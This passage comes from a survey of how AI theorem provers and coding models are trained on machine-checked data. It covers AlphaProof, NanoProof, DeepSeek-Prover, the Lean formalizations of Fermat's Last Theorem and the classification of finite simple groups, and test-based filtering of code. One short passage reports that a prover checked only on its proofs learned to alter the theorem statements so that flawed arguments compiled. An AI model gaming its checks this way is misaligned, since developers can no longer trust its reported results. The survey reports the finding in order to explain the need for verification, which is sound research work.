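A prover can also write the entire proof at once and have Lean check only the result. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) credits the 2023 system Baldur with pioneering this approach. The model has to work out which goals remain after each tactic, whereas a step-by-step prover reads them from Lean, but developers can use any language model without building search software around it. Goedel-Prover-V2, a whole-proof model, solves 88.1% of the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts per problem. Seed-Prover, which relies heavily on Lean's feedback, has a reported score of 99.6%.

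Training on whole proofs is rejection sampling, as in the basic loop. DeepSeek-Prover and *Goedel-Prover* (2025) built large corpora this way (see "Building large collections of machine-written proofs"). The weakness of this method is that one bad line makes Lean reject the whole proof, including the correct parts.

Repair recovers some of that work by using Lean's error messages. Suppose the model writes the induction proof above but tries to close the second goal with `exact h₀`. Lean reports a mismatch at that line, because the goal is n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1) and `h₀` proves only n ≤ m. The model receives the failed proof and the message and writes a new version. If Lean accepts it, the developers gain a correct proof and an example of how to fix an error.

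| Design | Training data from a success | Training data from failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f (2020) | The tactics in the proof, and the goals that the search proved | Goals that the search visited but did not prove |
| GPT-f with expert iteration in Lean (2022) | The same, with the length of each goal's proof | Unproved goals, but only from searches that found a proof |
| HyperTree Proof Search | The tactics in the shortest proof, and solved goals for the critic | Dead ends, and estimates for well-explored open goals |
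| Whole-proof generation | The complete proof | A rejected attempt, useful only in reinforcement learning |
| Repair | The failed proof, the error message and the correction | Further rejected attempts |

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines step-by-step search with a far larger supply of statements. The company announced it in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the full method. The score is in "Competition results from 2021 to 2026 and what they owe to checkers".

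The prover is a network with 3 billion parameters that proposes tactics and estimates how many steps a proof still needs. DeepMind first trained it on code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. To give it enough problems to practice on, DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate mathematical problems written in ordinary language into Lean, a process called autoformalization. This turned about one million problems into 80 million formal statements, with several translations of each problem.

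The translator was also trained on its own checked output. Its training started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. The model then wrote new translations of problems that already had a trusted one, and AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. Translations that passed were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Even so, the translator was right on the first attempt for only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems.

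Wrong translations do limited harm here because the prover can still learn from them. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that 2n > n for every positive integer n, and the translation leaves out "positive". The statement is then false, since it fails for n = 0, but AlphaProof can disprove it and learn from the disproof. A training statement must be well formed and neither trivial nor too hard for the prover, but it doesn't have to match the original problem.

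The main training loop has four parts:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and decides at random whether the prover should prove or disprove it. It favors new statements and those that the prover solves only some of the time. Statements that the prover has repeatedly failed to solve get a tenth of the weight, and those it has mastered a thousandth.
2. The prover searches for a proof. The search budget starts at 250 simulations, each of which extends the search tree once, and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000.
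3. Lean checks the result. The steps of successful proofs and disproofs go into a store that holds up to 60 million of them, and the system discards failed searches.
4. The network trains on this store, mixed with 10% human proof steps from Mathlib. It learns to predict the tactic used at each goal and the number of steps left.

AlphaProof's design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In both systems, the network guides a search, the search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network learns from them. AlphaZero's opponent improves along with it, which keeps supplying positions of suitable difficulty. A theorem prover has no opponent, so AlphaProof needs the 80 million statements and the scheduler.

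AlphaProof also treats subgoals differently from HyperTree Proof Search. It scores a tactic by the longest proof among the subgoals the tactic creates, which favors splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty. It tends to explore the part that looks hardest first, because proving the easier parts is useless if the hardest can't be proved.

The main loop took about 80,000 days of computing on a single Google TPU chip, and the translation took another 100,000. Training greatly reduced the amount of search needed later. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, and earlier versions could not match that even with far more search.

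When AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it repeats the whole loop on variants of that problem, which DeepMind calls test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, while another program systematically changes the assumptions and conclusions. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then trains a copy of the prover further on the variants and the original problem together.

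Hubert and colleagues measured the effect of larger budgets using a corrected version of miniF2F, 258 non-geometry problems from past Olympiads, and 189 problems from PutnamBench.

| Computing per problem | miniF2F test | Past Olympiads | PutnamBench subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
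| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the two harder sets, 500 TPU-days of training on variants added 15 to 17 points to the result of a 12-hour search but used 1,000 times as much computation. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, had already added 10 to 12 points without any retraining. If that trend had continued, 1,000 times more search would have added roughly 12 to 14 points. The published results include no search of that size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the variants. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad number theory problems but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

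### What NanoProof cost to build

DeepMind released neither AlphaProof's code nor its training data, and Meta never made its prover available in a form that others could run. In 2026, Kripner and Straka published NanoProof, a small prover of the same kind, along with its data, software and weights. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, first on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and finally in a loop modeled on AlphaProof's, with about 97,000 machine-translated statements from a public dataset.

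The supervised training took 16 hours on four A100 processors, and the reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four AMD MI250 accelerators. The resulting prover solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test set with 16 attempts per problem. It solves more than HyperTree Proof Search did and uses about a ninetieth of the computation.

Kripner and Straka put AlphaProof's total computation at about 63,000 times NanoProof's. AlphaProof's total includes 500 TPU-days of test-time training for each of the 244 test problems. Counting only its main loop gives a ratio of about 17,000, which is the fairer comparison because NanoProof does no test-time training and its total excludes the computation used to translate its statements. But NanoProof is also much weaker than AlphaProof, which solves 96.3% of the test set after a two-minute search.

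NanoProof's software deletes every tactic that a proof doesn't need, which shortened 59% of proofs longer than one tactic. It cut a proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) from 30 tactics to 3. Only the short version of a proof enters the training data, in line with what Lample and colleagues found about shortest proofs.

The Lean REPL, a common tool for running Lean one step at a time, did not originally pass each tactic's result to Lean's kernel. NanoProof found that the tool had accepted 12 invalid proofs of miniF2F validation problems. In a training loop, such proofs would count as successes. Kripner and Straka added a kernel check for each new step and had Lean recheck every finished proof as a standalone file. AlphaProof's proofs go through a similar final check.

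A program without any learned model can now match NanoProof's score. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) reports that ViaLean, which combines hand-designed search rules with Lean's built-in automation, solves 122 of miniF2F's 244 test problems (50.0%) with one attempt at each. It merges equivalent goals and records what it has proved or failed to prove about them. The two projects may have used different versions of miniF2F, but a score near 50% is no longer strong evidence that a prover has learned much from its own proofs.

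## Building large collections of machine-written proofs

A prover trained on its own successful proofs needs formal statements to practice on, and people write these slowly. The hand-written practice set of Polu and colleagues had only 327 statements. Mathematics problems in ordinary language are far more plentiful, so builders of large proof collections use a language model to translate them into Lean and a prover to attempt proofs of the translated statements. Lean checks the proofs, but there is no comparable check that the translations are accurate, and much of the work in these pipelines goes into dealing with possible translation errors.

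### From a scraped problem to a Lean statement

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a pipeline whose stages recur in many later ones. They scraped high-school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions from the web and cleaned the results, leaving 869,659 problems, mostly in algebra and number theory. These problems state their conditions and goals explicitly, so they are easier to translate than problems in advanced topics that need new definitions.

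The generator, DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, was poor at writing Lean statements at first. The team fine-tuned it on MMA, a dataset that pairs formal statements from Mathlib with GPT-4's descriptions of them in ordinary language. Reversing each pair gives an example of translation into Lean, and the Lean is sure to be well formed because it comes from Mathlib.

Many of the first translations were too simple, so the team had the model grade each statement on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "poor" and discarded those with the two lowest grades. The grading instructions asked about relevance to current research and interdisciplinary potential, criteria poorly suited to school exercises, but the grades were still informative. With 128 attempts per problem, training on high-graded data gave a score of 42.6% on the miniF2F test set, compared with 38.1% for the same amount of low-graded data, a difference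 of 11 problems.

Other translations had hypotheses that contradicted each other. A contradiction implies everything, so such a theorem has a valid proof whatever its conclusion. One translation assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and went on to draw a conclusion about an angle. To find these cases, the team replaced the conclusion with `False` and had the model try to prove that:

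```lean
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) : False := by
  simpa using h₀ 1
```

The proof applies the first hypothesis to z = 1, which gives 1 = −1. The team dropped every statement whose hypotheses the model used to prove `False`. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the hypotheses are consistent, because the contradiction may be too hard for the model to find.

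The test also misses false statements. One scraped problem is to prove that D² = 154, where D is the determinant of a three-by-three matrix whose first row is a, b, c. The translation included the impossible assumption that D is the same for all nonzero a, b and c, and the test caught it. The paper then proposes a corrected version about any particular nonzero a, b and c. Its hypotheses are consistent, but the statement is false, because the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, so a = b = c = 1 gives D = 13 and D² = 169.

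### Searching for a proof and a disproof at once

The two filters left 712,073 statements, but Xin and colleagues found that at least 20% of these were still incorrect. A prover that attempts a false statement uses up its whole search budget without finding a proof. The team therefore searched for proofs of each statement and its negation in parallel, and stopped as soon as either search succeeded.

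Suppose 20 of 100 statements are false, the prover succeeds on one attempt in ten whenever a proof exists, and it stops after 128 failed attempts. Trying only to prove the statements takes about 3,360 attempts, with 800 spent on the true statements and 2,560 on the false ones. Trying to prove both each statement and its negation takes about 20 attempts per statement, or 2,000 in all. It also yields 100 proofs instead of 80, including 20 disproofs that can be used as training data, as in AlphaProof.

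But the method cannot settle a statement that holds for some values and fails for others, because the paper's version of the negation keeps the variables and hypotheses and denies only the conclusion. For example, the earlier mistranslation that 2n > n for every natural number n fails only at n = 0. Under this definition, its negation is that 2n ≤ n for every natural number n, which is also false, so neither search can succeed. The "corrected" determinant problem also holds for some values and fails for others, and disproving it takes a search for a counterexample.

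### How 870,000 problems became 8 million proofs

After each round, the team fine-tuned the model on the accepted proofs and used the new version to translate, filter and prove again. The miniF2F test score with 128 attempts rose from 34.0% in the first round to 46.3% in the fifth, compared with the 41.0% that HyperTree Proof Search had reached.

The final corpus has 8,066,621 items, more than nine for each scraped problem. The paper does not explain how it grew so large. The two-way search stops at the first success, so it adds at most one proof per statement in each round. Five rounds on 712,073 statements would give at most 3.6 million proofs. The rest presumably came from new translations of the same problems, or from keeping several proofs of one statement.

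The simplest way to make a corpus larger than its source is to translate each problem repeatedly. A model that translates a problem ten times may write ten different statements, and AlphaProof's developers obtained their 80 million statements this way. Intermediate steps of a proof can also become separate theorems, and a model can write variants of a problem it has solved. But all of these items derive from the same problems, so a corpus is less varied than its size suggests. Xin and colleagues trained on subsets of their data to test the effect of size.

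| Training examples | miniF2F validation, 128 attempts | miniF2F test, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| 1,000 | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| 10,000 | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| 100,000 | 36.1% | 37.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| 8,066,621 | 42.6% | 40.2% |

Going from 100,000 examples to 8 million added only 6 solved problems out of 244 on the test half and 16 on the validation half, though the paper describes this as steady improvement with each large increase in data. The five rounds brought a larger gain of 12 points on the test half, and each round both added data and improved the model that wrote it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training runs, but it suggests that a better translator and prover mattered more than the amount of data.

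Translated problems were also more useful for training than Mathlib. Expert iteration on Mathlib's theorems alone gave 31.2% on the test half of miniF2F, against 42.6% with translated problems. However, the translated set had 13 times as many tokens, and its school and competition problems resemble the benchmark's.

### Getting theorems out of problems that defeat the prover

A pipeline that keeps only complete proofs gets nothing from a problem that is slightly too hard. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) addresses this by having a large general-purpose model outline the proof first. The outline is valid Lean except for gaps, which the word `sorry` marks. An outline of a short proof might look like this:

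```lean
theorem product_bound (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 10) : a * b ≤ 25 := by
  have h₁ : b = 10 - a := by sorry
  have h₂ : a * (10 - a) = 25 - (a - 5) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₃ : 0 ≤ (a - 5) ^ 2 := by sorry
  rw [h₁, h₂]
  linarith
```

A smaller prover then works on each gap as a separate theorem. As in step-by-step search, this takes far fewer attempts than getting every part right at once. Once every gap has a proof, the pipeline combines the proofs and Lean checks the complete one. The developers get a proof that the small prover would rarely have written unaided, along with proofs of the three steps.

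Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, instead recover subgoals from failed proofs. The Lean tactic `extract_goal` turns an unproved goal from an attempt, together with its assumptions, into a standalone statement. If an attempt at the theorem above got stuck on `h₂`, that identity would become a new, easier training problem. A failed attempt may have tried to prove something false, so the team also adds the negation of the extracted statement to the training set.

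A general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, also adjusts the difficulty of problems before they are translated. It first tries to solve a problem in ordinary language, then writes simpler versions or subproblems if the prover failed on the original, or harder variants if the prover solved it. After translation, a language model removes trivial statements and replaces those it judges incorrect with their negations. This filtering discards some good statements by mistake, but saves the prover many hopeless searches. The variants all start from an existing problem, whereas other projects have models invent conjectures freely (see "Making new problems when the human supply runs short").

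The 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 84.6% of the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts per problem. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which generated the proofs used in the smaller model's initial training, solves 82.4%. The new problems are only one possible reason for the smaller model's higher score, because Lin and colleagues also trained it to repair proofs using Lean's error messages and added a stage of reinforcement learning.

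Kimina-Prover and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also from 2025, put more weight on that last stage. Both projects train models to reason at length while working toward a Lean proof, using Lean's check of the proof as the reward. The formal statements are the lasting dataset, because the model writes new proofs during training. People annotated some of the Kimina statements by hand, and later projects have reused them.

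### What checking every item buys

In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a corpus in two parts, one fully checked and the other mostly unchecked. For the fully checked part, they used Goedel-Prover-V2's translator to put problems from public datasets into Lean. A model translated each Lean statement back into ordinary language, and the team discarded any that no longer matched the original problem. Goedel-Prover-V2 then wrote the proofs, usually with two attempts per statement.

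| Tier | Origin of the problems | Candidates | Accepted by Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Simplified versions of medium problems that had failed | 331,069 | 262,247 (79%) |
| Medium | Problems from three public datasets | 852,641 | 239,824 (28%) |
| Hard | New variants of competition problems | About 1.32 million | 338,683 (26%) |

The team built the easy tier from failed proof attempts. They sorted Lean's error messages into seven types and had language models write a simpler problem about the step that had gone wrong. For example, if a tactic had failed to simplify an equation, the new problem was just that simplification. This more than doubled the number of accepted proofs in the easy and medium tiers. The three tiers hold about 840,000 proofs, which the team used in order of difficulty.

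For the second part, a language model rewrote the accepted statements in five ways: as a simpler case, a generalization, a useful lemma, a single step of the proof, or a rewording. Pythagoras-Prover, by then trained on the first part and with reinforcement learning, wrote one proof for each new statement. The team kept a proof if it referred to the statement it was meant to prove, without checking it in Lean. These proofs and the ones Lean had accepted during reinforcement learning made a set of about 2 million. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000, which implies that roughly 240,000 proofs in the whole set are invalid.

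The sample did well because the statements were easy for this prover. They came from problems whose proofs the model had already trained on. At a pass rate of 88%, a perfect filter can raise the share of valid proofs by only 12 percentage points. In the medium tier, Lean accepted a proof for just 28% of the statements, so skipping the check would have produced a training set that was mostly wrong. Checking therefore helps most where the prover usually fails. Within the unchecked set, the invalid proofs are probably concentrated among the hardest variants.

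The paper's ablation gives scores on the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | After fine-tuning on the checked part | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover 4B | 79.1% | 86.1% |
| Pythagoras-Prover 32B | 84.0% | 89.8% |

Leang and colleagues credit the gain to the mostly unchecked variants, but the finished models had also gone through reinforcement learning, which they say brought modest further gains. The experiment shows that a model can improve when trained on data that is about one-eighth invalid, but not whether the invalid data did harm, because the team did not train a model on the same variants with the failures removed. They say that checking everything would have cost too much, although they had already checked about 2.5 million candidates with Lean to build the first part of the data.

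The team found that it had to compare the theorem statement with the original as well as check the proof. When the team checked only the proof, the model learned to change the statement to fit a flawed argument, producing proofs that compiled but proved a different theorem.

Leang and colleagues also built a harder benchmark by rewriting the miniF2F test problems in similar ways. Every prover they tested lost accuracy on it. Their 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover lost 2.9 points and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 lost 4.5. Pythagoras-Prover had trained on problems rewritten in the same ways, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the format.

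### Mistranslated statements in the training data

DeepSeek-Prover's error rate of at least 20% applies to all the statements that survived its filters. Lin and colleagues report a much higher rate among the unsolved problems in Goedel-Pset-v1, an earlier collection. People examined a sample of those problems and found that over 80% were mistranslated. The two figures are compatible. If 200 of 1,000 statements are wrong, and a prover solves 750 of the 800 correct ones and none of the wrong ones, then 80% of the remaining 250 are wrong. A developer who searches the unsolved statements for hard problems will therefore find mostly broken ones, and the proportion of broken ones rises as the prover improves.

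Mistranslations that make a statement false tend to drop out or enter the corpus as correct disproofs, but those that make a statement trivial get in easily because the prover succeeds on them. Xin and colleagues present one such trivial statement, about two functions f and F defined with binomial coefficients, as a faithful translation. In the Lean version, for every n ≥ 2 there is a k such that, if f(k) = n(n − 1)/2, then there is an m such that, if F(m) = n(n − 1)/2, then m = k. Choosing m equal to k makes this true for any two functions. The proof is valid, but a model trained on it learns nothing about binomial coefficients.

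Better translators reduce the problem. Lin and colleagues trained theirs by expert iteration, keeping a translation only if Lean accepted its syntax and a language model judged its meaning correct. The first round used 50,000 translations by Claude Sonnet 4, each with written reasoning. On 300 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, their translator passed on 228, still failing on about a quarter, while Kimina's passed on 161.

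Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, rely on general-purpose coding models, which they say now outperform smaller models trained for Lean. Their system, Theo, translates whole research papers into Lean, and these papers often use concepts missing from Mathlib. When Theo writes a new definition, it also tries to prove several well-known facts about the concept, as a programmer writes unit tests. If a proof fails, the definition may be wrong or awkward to use. To check a theorem's statement, two different models translate the Lean code, with its comments removed, back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. They also compare the code with the original directly. These checks catch errors, but the paper points out that no mechanical test can establish that a formal statement matches one in natural language.

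Theo also proved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench, which supplies the formal statements, at an average cost of about $5 per problem. Pythagoras-Prover solved 93 of the benchmark's 672 problems, with 2,048 attempts at each. The provers trained on the specialized corpora described above are therefore no longer the strongest available.

### Lean code by the million lines

General-purpose models have also begun to produce Lean code on a much larger scale. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, including about 2.5 million of generated boilerplate. By Anthropic's estimate, the code is more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the agents used about six billion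 output tokens to write it.

The Fermat code contains fewer proved statements than DeepSeek-Prover's 8 million, which are translations of separate exercises. The Claude agents wrote their statements as steps toward one goal, so the theorems build on one another and reach research-level mathematics, which is scarce in the corpora based on competition problems. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it.

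Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics, has since released larger projects. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announces a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations, the named units of Lean code such as definitions and theorems. Nine days later, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a library of some 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

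The statement of Axiom's classification theorem is in Tau Ceti, a shared library that the company does not own. According to Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative's *Tau Ceti*, people decide which mathematics the library should cover, and AI systems write all the code. Other AI systems review the code against rubrics written by people, which include checks for misformalizations and vacuous statements. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London notes that the file with the classification statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means.

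Much of this code is publicly available for training models. Anthropic and Axiom have put the Fermat and classification proofs on GitHub, and Tau Ceti has an open-source licence. It is not known whether any developer has trained a model on this code. Anthropic's announcement presents the Fermat project as progress in checking mathematics and does not mention training. Axiom says that AI agents can import the Stacks library into new proofs, which requires no training. ZenML reports, in a secondhand summary of Axiom's methods, that the company keeps a very large database of Lean proofs, many of them synthetic, and sees it as a competitive advantage. This suggests that Axiom trains on machine-written proofs, but it is unclear which ones it uses or how much they help.

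The effect of such training is just as uncertain. Anthropic says its code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept, and Lample and colleagues found that a prover learned much more from the shortest proofs than from all valid ones. Developers might therefore have to shorten the proofs first. They would also have to supply the right definitions with each excerpt, because a lemma from the middle of the Fermat proof makes little sense without the code it depends on. Rechecking edited proofs could take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat code, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

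## Code data checked by running it

Few programming problems come with a formal statement to prove, so developers who want checked code data usually run each program on a set of tests. The simplest items are self-contained, with a task description, a candidate solution and tests. Developers run the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time and memory limits, so that a faulty program can't hang or damage the machine. Tasks set in whole software projects need a more complex setup (see "Turning software repositories into training tasks").

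### One item from prompt to accepted example

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KodCode*, illustrate their pipeline with a small task, a function that counts the 1s in the binary form of a whole number. One model writes the task. GPT-4o then writes both a solution and three tests for it, which amount to the following:

```python
def count_ones(number):
    return bin(number).count("1")

for value, expected in [(5, 2), (7, 3), (15, 4)]:
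    assert count_ones(value) == expected
```

The sandbox runs the tests, and all three pass. A coverage tool confirms that they cover every branch of the solution. If a test had failed, GPT-4o would have rewritten both the solution and the tests, up to ten times, because a wrong test would reject every correct solution. The accepted task and tests are ready for reinforcement learning. To produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 writes three answers with reasoning, and the team keeps those that pass.

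The three tests are correct but weak. A function that returns `(n + 1).bit_length() - 1` passes all of them, yet it gives 3 for the number 8, whose binary form, 1000, contains a single 1. Requiring full branch coverage would not help, because neither function has branches.

The pipeline produced 279,000 verified items, and rewording these as code-completion tasks brought the total to 447,000, with 7.5 tests each on average. To audit the method, Xu and colleagues applied it to 381 LiveCodeBench problems that already had trusted tests. Only 190 of GPT-4o's solutions passed the tests it had written, but 189 of those also passed the trusted ones. The filter let through almost no errors in this audit but discarded half the problems. Retrying recovers some of them. Across the whole collection, allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with a passing solution by more than 20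 percentage points, and the next five attempts added about 4.

### Where the tests come from

Past programming contests are an obvious source of problems with tests, because organizers write tests to catch wrong programs. DeepCoder, an open dataset for reinforcement learning, combines three collections into 24,000 problems with at least five tests each, according to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025). Such tests can contain mistakes. *CodeScaler* (2026) draws on the same three collections and keeps a problem only if its official solution passes every test.

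Many contest sites publish only a few simple tests. Running a trusted reference program on new inputs gives the expected outputs for more tests. To produce these inputs, *rStar-Coder* (2025), from Microsoft Research Asia, has GPT-4o write two functions for each problem, one that generates inputs of a chosen size and another that checks whether they obey the problem's limits. Sizes go up to 100,000, which exposes programs that give right answers but run too slowly. When GPT-4o wrote inputs directly, none was larger than 1,000.

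Newly invented problems have no reference program, so a model also has to supply the expected outputs. When asked for them directly on contest problems, GPT-4o was right only 12.7% of the time in the Microsoft team's test, probably because it had to work out by itself what a program would compute.

The team's alternative is to check whether several solutions agree. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, writes 16 programs for each problem, and the sandbox runs all of them on at least 50 inputs. If at least 60% of the programs produce identical outputs on every input, the team accepts those programs and their outputs. The reasoning is that correct programs must agree, while wrong ones usually fail in different ways. On 64 problems with known solutions, majority voting gave the right output for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. *X-Coder* (2026) reports 94.7% for a similar vote.

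Programs agree much more often on easy problems. Suppose wrong programs never agree with one another, so a problem is kept only if at least 10 of the 16 programs are correct. A problem with a 70% pass rate is then kept 82% of the time, and one with a 30% pass rate less than 1% of the time. The Microsoft team lowered the threshold to 40% for problems derived from harder contest tasks, which would raise the chance of keeping a problem with a 30% pass rate to about 18%. The lower threshold also makes it easier for a wrong answer to be accepted when several programs misread the problem in the same way. *CodeScaler* adds that programs often fail to agree on challenging tests, so the procedure discards those too.

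A correct test is useless if every program passes it. *EvoSyn* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs 16 solutions against 16 model-written tests. It scores each solution by how many tests it passes, and each test by the difference in score between the solutions that pass it and those that fail it. It discards problems whose tests do not separate the solutions.

In *Combinatorial Synthesis*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for weak tests by having a model write near misses, solutions that overlook an edge case or make a false assumption. The faulty bit-counting function would be one, and a test on the number 8 would catch it. When near misses pass, the model revises the program that generates the tests. On 5,000 tasks, this raised the average number of tests from 15 to 35.

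### From selecting answers to training on them

Researchers ran programs to choose among answers before they commonly did so to make training data. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for a contest problem and discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, about 99% of them. It grouped the rest by their outputs on further inputs and submitted at most ten. DeepMind did not train the model on the programs that passed. Salesforce's CodeRL, also from 2022, gave the model a reward of 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. Meta's RLEF (2024) shows the model the results of public tests, lets it revise its program, and then bases the reward on private tests. This trains the model to use error messages as well as to write code.

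More recent work has focused on supplying tasks and solutions. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) built one of the largest collections by having DeepSeek-R1 answer contest problems many times. The table compares results for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Data from | Size | Tests | Training | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | 736,712 solutions to 28,904 problems | None applied to the final dataset | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 51.3% |
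| *rStar-Coder* | 580,000 solutions to 418,000 problems | Reference programs, or agreement among solutions | Fine-tuning on QwQ-32B's solutions | 57.3%, up from 17.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | 5,000 tasks sampled from KodCode | Written by GPT-4o with the solution | Reinforcement learning | 22.8%, up from 16.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 5,000 tasks | Written by a model and revised using near misses | Reinforcement learning | 25.4%, up from 16.2% |

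The fine-tuned models improved far more because they were trained to imitate long reasoning from much stronger models. The models in the last two rows, which Zheng and colleagues trained, learned from their own attempts. The rStar-Coder model came close to its teacher, QwQ-32B, which scores 63.4%.

Invented problems can add to human ones or partly replace them. The rStar-Coder model reached 49.7% when trained only on solutions to human-written problems, 46.8% with only the invented ones and 57.3% with both. In the reinforcement-learning comparison, training on 5,000 human problems from the TACO collection gave 22.6%, about the same as KodCode. Zheng and colleagues' tasks gave better results than either, but they were much harder than KodCode's and came from a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the comparison cannot show how much the stronger tests contributed. The section "Making new problems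 when the human supply runs short" covers how models invent such problems.

### Does filtering improve fine-tuning data?

Ahmad and colleagues had tests for many of their problems but released the solutions unfiltered, because filtering had made their model worse. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 54.1% on LiveCodeBench when fine-tuned on all 445,618 solutions in a subset of their data. It scored 47.0% when fine-tuned on only the 151,251 solutions that passed the tests, and 52.3% when fine-tuned on an equal number that failed.

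The failing solutions came from harder problems, so the two smaller sets differed in difficulty as well as correctness. Filtering had shifted the mix toward easy problems, as rejection sampling does in mathematics.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which filtering code data with model-written tests did not help. GPT-4o-mini wrote a test for each Python answer in a pool of 45,000 question–answer pairs. The team then fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 filtered pairs and another on 16,000 random pairs. The model trained on filtered data scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5% for the other, and also did worse on two other contest benchmarks. This is evidence against filtering with a single test written by a small model, whose tests may be wrong on hard problems.

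The same project found that the effect of checking can depend on the size of the model being trained. Its earlier dataset used several kinds of checks across mathematics, code and puzzles. Checking the data lowered the average code score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 24.2% to 21.8%, but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 43.8% to 45.8%. A later version of the study, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, compared many ways of filtering answers at equal dataset size. None improved enough on training with every answer to justify the smaller dataset. The best filter for code was a classifier that was trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's and did not run the programs.

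In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) separated some of these effects. They fine-tuned Cohere's Command 7B on mixtures that usually included 70,000 synthetic code examples, and averaged each result over three runs. Their main comparisons give the change in pass@1, averaged across several coding benchmarks.

| Change to the training data | Effect on pass@1 |
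|---|---|
| Tests that target edge cases, instead of basic tests | About +3 points |
| Tests written to make at least one candidate solution fail, instead of edge-case tests | About +1 point |
| Two required tests instead of one | About +3 points |
| More than two required tests | A decline |
| 40% hard and 20% easy problems, instead of the reverse | About +6 points |
| Mostly passing solutions, instead of mostly failing ones, to the same problems | About +3 points |

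The last row is the clearest evidence that correctness itself helps. It compares two sets of 41,000 solutions to the same problems. The "correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the "incorrect" ones 5%. Correct solutions are more useful when the problems are the same, but a filter that also removes hard problems can do more harm than good, which explains how Ahmad and colleagues could get better results with failing solutions.

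Gureja and colleagues also relaxed the requirement to pass every test. Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests gave the best results in most of the four programming languages they tried. On LBPP, a benchmark of difficult human-written problems, lowering the threshold to 70% raised scores by about 1 point with edge-case tests but lowered them by half a point with basic ones. Many wrong programs already pass weak tests, and a lower threshold lets in more.

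Relaxing the threshold can help because when a solution fails a test, the test is often wrong. Human programmers wrote their own tests for a sample of Python solutions, and 49% of the solutions that had failed the model-written tests passed the human-written ones. Having a language model judge the solutions worked about as well as edge-case tests, though the two methods chose largely different solutions.

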